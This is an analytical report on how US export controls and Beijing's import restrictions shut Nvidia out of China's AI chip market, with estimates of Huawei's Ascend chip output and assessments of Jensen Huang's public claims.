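"Largely conceded to Huawei" names the biggest winner correctly but describes the market as a whole poorly. Huawei made about half of the Chinese AI chips shipped in 2025, and about a dozen other companies made the rest. Since then, those companies and AMD have together taken at least as much of the market from Nvidia as Huawei has. Huang's word in May 2026 was "them", which was more accurate than the headlines because it seems to have included the smaller chipmakers.

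### What the Chinese chipmakers earn

Huawei is not publicly traded and does not report AI chip revenue separately, so outsiders can only estimate it roughly from shipments. Assuming an average price of $10,000 per chip, the 812,000 chips shipped in 2025 would have brought in $8.1 billion, and the 572,000 shipped in early 2026 another $5.7 billion. At $15,000 per chip, both totals would be 50% higher. Huawei also sells Ascend chips inside complete systems with its own networking equipment, which makes it hard to separate the price of the chips from the rest.

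Moore Threads, a listed chipmaker that the Chinese press often calls China's Nvidia, had revenue of 1.736 billion yuan ($257 million) in the first half of 2026. That was 147% more than a year earlier and more than its revenue for all of 2025, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). Its gross profit was 989 million yuan, a margin of 57%, and it nearly eliminated its net loss.

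These results support Huang's point that protection gives Chinese chipmakers money to invest, though the amounts are still small next to Nvidia's. In one quarter of 2026, shortly before it stopped shipping, Nvidia took in more than nine times as much from selling licensed Hopper chips to China as Moore Threads did from all its products in six months.

### What the loss has cost Nvidia

China once accounted for at least a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue. In the quarter to October 2026, the $2.4 billion of Hopper sales made up 2.2% of that revenue. But Nvidia's total revenue grew faster than it had before the company lost most of its Chinese business.

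| Quarter ending | Total revenue | Growth in a year | Sales to China of H20 or Hopper chips | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44.1 billion | 69% | $4.6 billion | 10.4% |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 62% | about $50 million | 0.1% |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | 85% | none under the H200 licences | 0% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 103% | $2.4 billion | 2.1% |

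Nvidia began leaving China out of its forecasts in August 2025. It did so again that November, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q3 FY 2026*, and in August and November 2026. The exclusion is narrower than many reports suggest. In its August outlook, Nvidia assumed no "Data Center compute revenue from China", which leaves room for other products, such as gaming chips. Nvidia also still sold data center chips to China when it could. Its revenue for the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, compared with a forecast of $108.0 billion, and the Hopper sales to China account for almost a third of the difference.

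In May 2025, Huang put China's AI chip market at $50 billion, or $12.5 billion a quarter if that is a yearly total. Nvidia would bring in about $6.9 billion a quarter in China at the 55% share IDC gives it for 2025, and about $11.9 billion at its former 95%. Those amounts equal 6% and 10% of its revenue in the latest quarter. The market may have grown since Huang's estimate, in which case Nvidia is missing more revenue.

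A few billion dollars a quarter is more than the total revenue of most chip companies, but Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose by $58.8 billion between October 2025 and October 2026, more than Huang's estimate for a full year of the Chinese market. Nvidia reported that its gross margin rose from 73.4% to 74.8% over the same year, so it evidently did not have to cut prices to find other buyers.

Nvidia still earns some money from Chinese demand outside China, such as when a data center in Malaysia buys its chips to serve a Chinese customer. These sales have made up for some of the business it has lost inside China.

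Nvidia's results thus give little support to the idea that the controls have crippled the company, and Huang does not claim that they have. He warns about future platforms and standards, and Nvidia could grow for years before any such loss appeared in its accounts. Its growth also depends on continued spending by customers outside China. Xiang Ligang, the Chinese telecoms expert, told Tao and Chi that the next round of orders would depend on how much those customers earn from AI once their data centers are running. If they earn too little and cut back, the loss of Chinese customers will hurt Nvidia more than it does now.

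## Why licensed H200 sales failed, and what Trump's visits to China changed

For almost all of 2026, US policy allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to approved Chinese buyers, but few of the chips reached them because Beijing would let in fewer than Washington had licensed. This counts against Huang's view that American export controls caused the loss of the market. His best reply is that Washington's treatment of earlier chips led Beijing to refuse the H200.

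### From the H20 to the H200

Beijing first turned down a licensed chip, the H20, in September 2025. Washington had licensed sales to only some customers, which may also explain part of the collapse in H20 sales that autumn. Nusca attributes Nvidia's exclusion from China by October to both the export controls and resistance from Beijing.

Meanwhile, Huang was lobbying for permission to sell a better chip. He met Trump to discuss export controls, and days later, on 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

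Trump wanted a share of Nvidia's China chip sales and "started at 50 percent", Huang told members of two House committees on 1 December 2026, according to the transcript quoted in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). Huang said he suggested 15%, the rate for the H20, and accepted when Trump decided on 25%. Nvidia had $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026. A 25% share of that is $600 million, compared with $1.2 billion at 50% and $360 million at 15%.

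Huang told the committees that the chance to compete in China was "a big gift for us". He estimated the market Nvidia had left behind at about $100 billion a year, twice his May 2025 figure. He also said Nvidia would comply if the government asked for the same 25% on Blackwell chips.

Democrats objected to selling export permissions at all. "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips," Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said of the H20 arrangement in 2025. Their objection also gave Chinese buyers reason to worry that permission based on one president's bargain might not outlast his presidency.

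### The licence terms

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the administration collected its share as an import duty. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip bound for China would not normally enter the United States. On 14 January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% duty on imports of such chips, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports* (2026). A new BIS rule encouraged companies to ship the chips through the United States by offering a more favorable license review only for exports from there and keeping the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries.

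That rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January. BIS would now consider applications for the H200, equivalent chips and weaker ones case by case, as long as the same chips were on sale in the United States. The law firm summary Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS eases rules on exports of chips to China* (2026) lists further conditions:

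- shipments to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States;
- an independent laboratory had to check every shipment, to confirm that the chips performed as the licence application described;
- the existing bans on military users and uses still applied;
- the Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers, so that nobody unauthorized could use the chips remotely.

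Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This is close to Huang's own argument.

ArentFox Schiff warned that the conditions would require companies to spend money gathering information before they could apply. The screening condition also required Chinese companies to police their customers to American standards, which Beijing had reason to dislike. But the detailed conditions can't have caused China's initial refusal, which came before them. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, reported the new rule on 13 January and cited an earlier story in which David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that China was "rejecting" the H200. By then China was signaling that it would allow purchases only in "special circumstances", according to investingLive's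 *US eases Nvidia H200 export rules to China under strict conditions* (2026).

### Licences and orders

Nvidia reported its first H200 licence in February. On 17 March Huang said the company had licences for multiple Chinese customers and was "restarting our manufacturing" for them. *What Did Jensen Huang Say About Nvidia's China Plans?* (Suresh, 2026) also quotes him as saying, "Our supply chain is getting fired up." He said the outlook in China was different from a few weeks before.

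The scale of the licensing became public only on 19 November, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the government's records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000 from Nvidia and its American rival AMD, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Cameron puts the number of Nvidia H200s at nearly 580,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 chips and Alibaba 75,000.

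EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and that the entries read "Approved, not shipped". J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) dates the BIS summary to 11 May, so the summary can't show whether any chips arrived later.

An H200 sale to China needs permission from both Washington and Beijing, so the lower limit determines how many chips Chinese companies can buy. Beijing's limit was lower. In July the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others they could get permission to buy some H200s for training, while using Chinese processors first for inference. The total might be fewer than 200,000, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).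 That is about a third of the number Washington had licensed by May. BIS had approved only about 26% of the chips that companies asked for, but this figure may overstate how much Washington restricted sales, because some applications may have been pending in May and several suppliers may have applied to serve the same customer.

### Trump's visit to Beijing in May

Trump traveled to Beijing in May 2026 for a summit with Xi Jinping. Huang was in the city at the same time, ABC News reports. A few days later, on 20 May, Huang told CNBC that Nvidia had largely conceded the Chinese market.

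The summit could have reopened sales by getting Xi to approve H200 imports or Trump to offer a newer chip. Washington had little left to give on the H200, since BIS had approved hundreds of thousands by 11 May, with about ten Chinese companies cleared to buy them. But on 20 May Kress still did not know whether China would let the chips in, and Blackwell remained off limits, so any understanding Trump and Xi reached on chips had not reopened sales.

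This probably explains the timing of Huang's remark. In March he had been restarting production, and the meeting between the two presidents was probably his best chance of getting Chinese approval. The meeting ended without it, and he then had to present quarterly results to investors who wanted to know what to expect. Telling them to expect nothing was safer, because any later sales would be a pleasant surprise. A loss that sounds final is also a better argument against the export controls than one that might be reversed.

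Huang's remark to CNBC that "we've evacuated that market" describes 2025 better than May 2026. In May, Nvidia had licences and approved customers, and was waiting for the Chinese government.

On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "very few shipments" had been made under the H200 licences and called the quantity "trivial", according to Quaggin. These were still the first deliveries since Trump approved the sales seven months earlier.

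### The chips in Hong Kong and Nvidia's halt

More chips shipped after July, but most only reached Hong Kong, where about 600,000 H200s were waiting by early November. China had let several major internet companies receive about 10,000 each, one person told Reuters, and small quantities had entered by indirect routes. If "several" means four to six, those companies received 40,000 to 60,000 chips in total.

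Nvidia's accounts suggest a somewhat higher number. Its $2.4 billion of licensed sales would be 96,000 H200s at an assumed $25,000 each. That estimate depends heavily on the price, and Nvidia may have recorded sales of chips that were still in Hong Kong. The evidence points to deliveries in the tens of thousands, perhaps around 100,000, well below both Washington's approvals and the limit Beijing reportedly offered in July.

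Kessler's "very few" had covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, so nearly all of the stockpile must have arrived between mid-July and early November. Nvidia, its distributors or its customers were still betting on Chinese approval months after Huang said he had conceded the market. The stockpile also contains slightly more H200s than BIS had licensed by May, so either BIS issued more licences over the summer or some of the chips reached Hong Kong without one.

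On 17 November Kress announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. AsiaOne reports that she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia already had a stockpile of unsold chips that Beijing would not let in, so it had little reason to add more.

US politics may have mattered too. Huang had resigned five days earlier over his relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace". George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Kok and colleagues that Nvidia would not want to be accused again of being "too cosy with China".

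Two days after the halt, Mast's records made a resumption harder to defend. The committee pointed out that the approved buyers Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD were on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The department added some approved buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, as Inquisitr notes, so the approvals were not necessarily careless. But that would have done little to reassure a Chinese company that had planned a data center around H200s.

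### The Shenzhen meeting in November

Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen in November. Before he arrived, PBS News' *The Nvidia scandal is heightening America's AI rivalry with China* (2026), an Associated Press article, already described chips as a source of tension. This time Washington tightened its rules just before the meeting. On 16 November, as Trump was about to leave for Asia, BIS announced its limits on foreign data centers that serve Chinese clients.

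The public results concerned how the two countries should use AI and did not change who may buy chips. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke writes that Trump spoke of agreement on the need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account was that AI should stay under human control.

Later events don't suggest a private bargain on supply. The data center rule took effect on 19 November. On 25 November, Kok and colleagues still described Nvidia's shipments as halted, the chips in Hong Kong as waiting for approval, and access to Nvidia's chips inside China as uncertain. In early December, the largest Chinese buyers were moving part of their Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers, which they would have had less reason to do if they expected the H200s soon.

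Washington had loosened its policy before the Beijing visit and tightened it before the Shenzhen one. Beijing withheld approval for large imports after both.

### Which government closed the market

The answer depends on the chip and the date.

| Period | Washington's position | Beijing's position | Nvidia's sales of these chips in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to July 2025 | Blocked the H20 | Had not yet banned purchases | H20 sales stopped |
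| August to October 2025 | Licensed the H20 for some customers | Banned purchases in September | About $50 million in the quarter to October |
| January to mid-July 2026 | Licensed the H200 for about ten companies | Allowed purchases only in "special circumstances" | "Trivial", according to Kessler |
| Mid-July to October 2026 | H200 licences in force | Let some chips in, withheld large-scale approval | $2.4 billion in the quarter to October |
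| Since 17 November 2026 | Limited Chinese use of data centers abroad | Still withheld large-scale approval | Nvidia stopped shipping |

The US blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025, and China kept the market closed after the US relented. China's restriction was the main barrier to H200 sales through most of 2026. Huang's statement that US controls shut Nvidia out correctly explains how the closure began, but not what was stopping sales when he spoke to CNBC.

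Prices support this reading. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. A 25% duty would hardly have deterred buyers facing that price. American limits on the H200 do not explain the shortage either, with 600,000 of the chips in storage just across the border.

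Huang can fairly say that the United States kept Nvidia's more competitive Blackwell chips out of China. Washington has never licensed them for sale there, though customers clearly wanted them, since servers containing them sold unofficially for more than 20 million yuan. Nobody knows whether Beijing would admit them. But Huang accepts holding back the newest chips. He recommends a policy close to licensing an older but still useful chip, as Washington did with the H200, and Beijing largely prevented that from working in its first year.

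### Whether Washington taught Beijing to refuse

Huang's supporters can answer that the controls caused China's refusal. Before 2022, Chinese companies bought Nvidia's best chips freely. By the time Washington offered the H200, it had barred those chips and then, at least for a time, each weaker version Nvidia made to replace them. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that companies building on the H200 might lose their supply too.

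The sequence fits this account. China banned purchases five months after Washington blocked the H20 and within weeks of the first new licences. Huawei's output is unlikely to have changed enough in those weeks to explain the decision, whereas Washington had just made two quick policy reversals. ABC News notes that Beijing had switched to promoting domestic chips by the time Trump agreed to H200 sales. Tan Kong Yam, an economist in Singapore, told Kok and colleagues that China had learned it could not depend on "the goodwill of individual American corporate leaders". The same reasoning applies to a licence that an American official can withdraw.

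The controls also made it easier for Beijing to refuse Nvidia's chips. Chinese companies that had lost their supply of H20s had already begun rewriting their programs for other chips, so a ban on new Nvidia purchases would disrupt them less than it would have in 2021. Beijing may have wanted to limit Nvidia for years and waited until the disruption was acceptable.

That possibility is the main weakness of the reply. Chinese leaders had sought an independent chip industry long before 2022, and a government with that aim would eventually want its companies to stop buying from Nvidia, however reliable the supply. The controls could then have hastened the refusal without being its underlying cause. Huang's claim also becomes impossible to disprove if every Chinese refusal counts as a lesson learned from Washington.

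The two explanations make different predictions. If Beijing refuses because it fears another cutoff, a credible American promise of several years' supply, including spare parts, should persuade it to relax its limits. If it refuses in order to build up Huawei, it should tighten those limits as Huawei's production grows, even when Washington has done nothing new. Chinese planning documents from before October 2022 would also help distinguish the explanations if they showed whether officials already intended to restrict Nvidia once domestic chips were good enough. The reported offer of July 2026 fits both explanations, because reserving inference for Chinese chips gives Huawei customers and also protects services that have to run for years from an American cutoff.

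Beijing's treatment of another Nvidia product may better show why it objected to the H200. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The card is weaker than the H200 and complies with American export rules, so its supply should depend less on case-by-case approval, although Washington could change the rules again, as it did with the H20. If Beijing lets the cards in on that scale, its objection to the H200 was probably more about unreliable supply than about protecting Huawei. If it blocks them, protection becomes the more likely motive, because even these weaker cards would compete for much of the inference work that Beijing wants Chinese chips to do.

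## How many AI chips Huawei can make

Beijing can reject Nvidia's chips without much harm only if Chinese chipmakers can supply enough of their own. Soon after the Beijing summit in May 2026, Huang said China "obviously has all the chips they need", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. Outside estimates of Huawei's 2026 output range from about 250,000 to 2 million chips, and most of the difference comes from a few assumptions about factories and memory.

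### From wafer to finished chip

SMIC prints many copies of a processor on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimeters across, and cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. Some dies have defects and do not work. The share that works is the yield. Packaging companies then mount the good dies beside stacks of memory, with two processor dies in each of Huawei's current chips. A chip needs both parts, so the scarcer one sets the total:

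Chips = (wafers × dies per wafer × yield) ÷ dies per chip, up to a limit of (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Larger dies reduce the number of working chips Huawei gets from a wafer, because fewer fit and each is more likely to contain a defect. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that each die in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, is about 665 square millimeters, and each die in its successor, the Ascend 950, is about 400. Roughly 80 of the larger dies fit on a wafer, or 143 of the smaller. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of Huawei's small phone processors work, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would work at the same defect density.

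The same arithmetic gives a yield of about 18% for the 910C's dies and 35% for the 950's, so a wafer would produce 14 good 910C dies or 50 good 950 dies. The 950 has a lower rated speed than the 910C, but Huawei would still get more than twice as much computing power from a wafer of 950s.

Goldman Sachs assumes a yield of 23% for SMIC's advanced processes in 2026, rising to 50% in 2030 and 75% in 2035, according to *DeepSeek为什么要16000张卡？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网). TSMC's 7-nanometer process yields more than 90%. The table shows how many AI chips Huawei would get at these yields if SMIC used 10,000 wafers a month to make them for a year and memory supply didn't limit production.

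| Yield | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 1.1 million chips | 2.0 million chips |
| 50% | 2.4 million | 4.3 million |
| 75% | 3.6 million | 6.4 million |

Packaging also ruins some chips. Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of 910Cs fail at that stage, which would lower every figure in the 910C column.

A shortage of memory could limit Huawei's output regardless of SMIC's yield. Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the research firm SemiAnalysis expected China's largest memory maker, CXMT, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. (This is Dylan Patel, not the podcaster who interviewed Huang.) That is enough HBM for 250,000 chips. If Huawei had no other HBM, every number in the 910C column would fall to 250,000, even if SMIC tripled its yield.

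Huawei found a partial way around this limit. One version of the new chip, the 950PR, uses ordinary memory, which is slower than HBM but made in large numbers by Chinese factories. The yield therefore has its full effect on how many 950PRs Huawei can make. The other version, the 950DT, still needs HBM.

### How many dies SMIC can print

SMIC doesn't publish the capacity of its advanced lines. Patel and colleagues gave what they called a conservative estimate of 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. That would be more than enough for Huawei to make 750,000 Ascend 950s. Those chips would need 1.5 million good dies, which at a 23% yield means about 3,800 wafers a month, or 6% of the 2026 capacity.

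Goldman's forecast suggests much tighter supply. Goldman says Chinese factories met only 8% of the country's demand for advanced wafers in 2025, and its growth rates imply that they supplied about 10,000 wafers a month that year. The two estimates may be compatible if Goldman is counting only the usable part of each wafer, since 23% of 45,000 is also about 10,000. If it is counting whole wafers, the 750,000 chips would take about a quarter of China's advanced capacity in 2026.

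Huawei's AI chips also have to share that capacity. Huawei's phone processors and Cambricon's AI chips use the same family of SMIC processes, and Cambricon was aiming to make half a million AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Phone processors are better business for SMIC because they are small and therefore yield well.

SMIC says it makes no GPUs or other main AI processors, only supporting parts such as power management chips, according to Huxiu. Outside analysts assume it does make the main processors, and SMIC has good reason to be discreet about its work for Huawei, which is under American sanctions.

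Benjamin Ho, the Maybank strategist, told Kok and colleagues that SMIC is running at 98% of capacity. *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026), on the news site ifeng (凤凰网), reports the company's own figure as 97.3% for the third quarter of 2026, up from 93.7% in the second. These percentages cover all of SMIC's factories, which can process the equivalent of nearly 500,000 300-millimeter wafers a month, mostly with older technology. If the advanced lines account for 60,000 of those wafers, they must be running at close to 80% or more, even if all of SMIC's idle capacity is in those lines. So SMIC is busy, but we can't work out from its utilization rate how many AI chips it makes.

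Production is also slower than at TSMC. Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC and its partners take about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, while TSMC takes about three months for similar technology. At that pace, a chip finished in December began as a wafer around April, so any wafer capacity SMIC adds later in the year can't increase that year's output of finished chips.

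SMIC can't expand production as quickly as demand is growing because it can't buy EUV machines. It instead uses multipatterning, which prints a single chip layer in several steps, so each machine handles fewer wafers and each extra step can introduce a defect. SMIC can still get some older ASML machines that are good enough for 7-nanometer chips, according to Patel and colleagues.

They also report that Huawei is building its own factories. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer, after buying almost none in 2022. Some reports they cite suggest these factories could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. If so, estimates based on SMIC alone are too low, though a new factory usually needs years to reach good yields.

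### Foreign stockpiles and Chinese memory

Much of what Huawei sold in 2025 had key parts made outside China. TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei, in breach of the export controls, because Huawei ordered them through another company. That is enough for about 1.4 million 910Cs. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC dies and South Korean memory in the 910C. Huawei's 2025 sales are therefore a poor measure of what Chinese factories can make on their own.

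The US announced its HBM controls in December 2024 but didn't enforce them for about four weeks. In that time, a rush of orders led Samsung to ship 7 million stacks to China. Patel and colleagues estimated the whole stockpile at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, and expected it to run out around the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks it lasted into 2026 and will run out by the end of the year.

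After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on Chinese memory makers. One of them, CXMT, used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis's forecasts that this will reach 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei will benefit only slowly because most of each year's new capacity comes late in the year and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. These delays cut Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Cambricon, Alibaba and others also want the memory, so Epoch AI projects that Huawei's share of CXMT's output will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028.

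Epoch AI calculates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. That figure leaves out chips with ordinary memory, such as the 950PR, which provide over 40% of the computing power in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. Huawei could keep making such chips, although its published plans through 2029 don't include more of them.

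Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, on what it calls optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory. The estimate is rough and is for a chip whose specifications Huawei has not announced. That output would be a huge increase, but still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

Beijing's requests in the 2025 trade talks suggest that it also saw memory as the tightest limit. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask it to restore access to TSMC or allow sales of better lithography machines to China.

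### The competing estimates

A Reuters story of 27 March, carried in BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei’s new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* (2026), cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter who said that Huawei planned to ship around 750,000 units of the 950PR. This figure often appears as Huawei's output for 2026, but it is a plan for one model and leaves out the 910C and the 950DT. Reuters later reported that output of the 950 would probably fall short of demand because of the controls on chipmaking tools (*China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch*).

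Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei would raise output to as many as 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Those dies would make 700,000 chips: 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 units of a new chip that was then expected to have four. The target included dies that Huawei already had in stock.

The table converts the main estimates to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C counts as about 0.79 of an H100 and a 950 as about 0.5. The conversion uses rated arithmetic speed, so it overstates Huawei's totals if Huawei's software gets less of that speed out of the chips than Nvidia's does. Where an estimate doesn't specify the model, the table uses the 910C, and it counts the older, single-die 910B as half a 910C.

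| Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2025** | | | |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | 160,000 | Official statement, June 2025 |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 320,000 | High end of public estimates |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | about 575,000 | Model of dies and memory |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | about 575,000 | Model of dies and memory |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 630,000 | Double the median case |
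| **2026** | | | |
| Patel and colleagues | 250,000–300,000 | 200,000–240,000 | Chinese HBM only |
| Huawei's plan, September 2025 | 700,000 | 630,000 | Unnamed sources |
| Huawei's plan, March 2026 | 750,000 | 380,000 | Unnamed sources, 950PR only |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | 650,000 | Assumed growth from 2025 |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 880,000 | Sum of four memory sources |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | 1.3 million | Double the median case |

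Feith told Congress that the Institute for Progress estimates Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A B300 equals about 2.3 H100s, so that is 140,000 to 370,000 H100-equivalents.

The higher estimates for 2025 look right. IDC later counted 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in China, very close to both models and to the case McGuire considered aggressive. The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 was far too low for Huawei's total sales, though it may have been closer for chips made entirely in China. McGuire also made the low figures look better supported than they were. He cites SemiAnalysis for 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but the firm's September article gave 805,000 for that year and a similarly low range for 2026.

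Huawei has already exceeded that low forecast for 2026. By IDC's count, it shipped 572,000 chips in the first half of the year, about twice what Patel and colleagues expected for the full year without foreign memory. They had assumed that the stockpile would be gone and dismissed ordinary memory as unsuitable for leading models. Epoch AI's later estimate totals 1.5 million chips: 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs made with leftover and smuggled foreign memory, 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM and 80,000 more with smuggled HBM. Epoch calls its smuggling estimate "highly speculative" because it infers the volume from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

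To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 chips in the second half, 62% more than in the first. That is possible, because Reuters' sources did not expect large shipments of the 950PR until the summer. But they also said mass production would begin in April. If SMIC started the first large batches of wafers only then, an eight-month production time would delay many of the 750,000 to 2027.

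Huawei's reported sales forecast fits the higher figure of 1.5 million chips. The company expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. At 1.5 million chips, the average price would be $8,000, slightly less than in 2025, which makes sense because the 950PR sells for about $6,900. At a million chips, it would be $12,000. However, Huawei based the forecast on orders, and it may not deliver all of them.

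A total between 1 million and 1.5 million therefore seems most likely. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times the top of that range. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, so its output amounts to 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are less than 4% of that, and no more than 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty.

### Whether China has all the chips it needs

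Chinese demand is a fairer test of Huang's claim than Nvidia's output, because meeting it could take far fewer chips than the whole world buys. Supply evidently still falls short of that demand. Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C had sold out there by late August and that Chinese chips could not fully replace the H200. In September, Huawei admitted at its annual conference that supply could not keep up, according to Peddie (2026) in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of 950PRs that spring, and the price rose 20% within weeks, The Information reported.

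Ho told Kok and colleagues that buyers of the latest chips, such as DeepSeek, wait more than a year. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs, according to Huxiu, which is half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said he would pay twice as much and that production capacity is the only obstacle. He expects the first Huawei training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026 (The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*), so the wait of more than a year may be for the whole order. Paying more does not necessarily shorten the wait. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, says the company gives priority to customers with earlier commitments over newcomers who offer more.

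The size of the shortage is harder to measure. If the 3.4 million AI chips in the licence applications to Washington were all H200s, they would equal almost four times Huawei's 2026 output, but the applications may overlap. Huawei would need more than a year at its 2026 production rate just to replace the estimated one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies can access abroad.

Huang's claim is therefore wrong about Chinese companies. It is also hard to reconcile with his own estimates of the market Nvidia has lost, because China would not be a $50 billion opportunity if it had all the chips it needed. His narrower claim in the same interview, that China had "more than ample" technology for national security purposes, is more defensible. The Chinese military could take what it needed from a million chips a year and leave private companies to wait, and no production figure can refute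 that. But people who want to keep the controls also worry about what those private companies could build.

Huang's claim to Dwarkesh Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" of AI chips is an exaggeration too. SemiAnalysis estimates 507,000 for 2024 and 805,000 for 2025. Including the first months of 2026, the total was roughly 1.5 million by the time he spoke.

### Exports

Huang told Fox Business that Huawei was already competing with American companies around the world and was "now exporting their technology out to the rest of the world". Huawei exports phones and network equipment, but there is little evidence that it exports AI chips. Four months after Huang's remarks, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) still described the company as exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt.

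Huawei publishes no export figures for its AI chips, but the 2025 totals suggest it exported few, if any. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis put its worldwide output at 800,000 and 805,000 chips, respectively, while IDC counted 812,000 shipped in China alone. These figures aren't precise enough to rule out exports of some tens of thousands, but if Huawei had sold enough chips abroad to threaten Nvidia, the output estimates would be noticeably higher than the count of domestic shipments.

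Huawei also has little reason to export while customers in China are waiting for its chips, as McGuire argued. It might still send some abroad at Beijing's urging, or to establish itself in a country before Nvidia does. A few showcase data centers would matter politically, but they would not make foreign developers depend on Huawei. Huawei would need a surplus of chips for that, and on Epoch AI's figures, Chinese memory makers can't supply enough memory for one before 2028.

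### Figures to watch in 2027

IDC's full-year count for 2026 will be the quickest check on Epoch AI's model. A Huawei total near 1.5 million would support the model, while one near a million would mean the 950PR arrived late or SMIC's yields were lower than expected. SMIC's quarterly results will be much less useful because they combine AI chips with everything else the company makes.

The 2027 total will be a better measure of China's independence, since the foreign stockpiles should be gone by then. McGuire's median case for that year is 2 million chips. If Huawei ships that many, and teardowns of the 950DT find Chinese dies and Chinese HBM, then the memory shortage is ending sooner than Epoch AI expects. Korean memory in those chips would suggest smuggling instead. How many chips Huawei can make with Chinese memory depends on CXMT's HBM capacity, which is forecast to be 55,000 wafers a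 month at the end of 2027.

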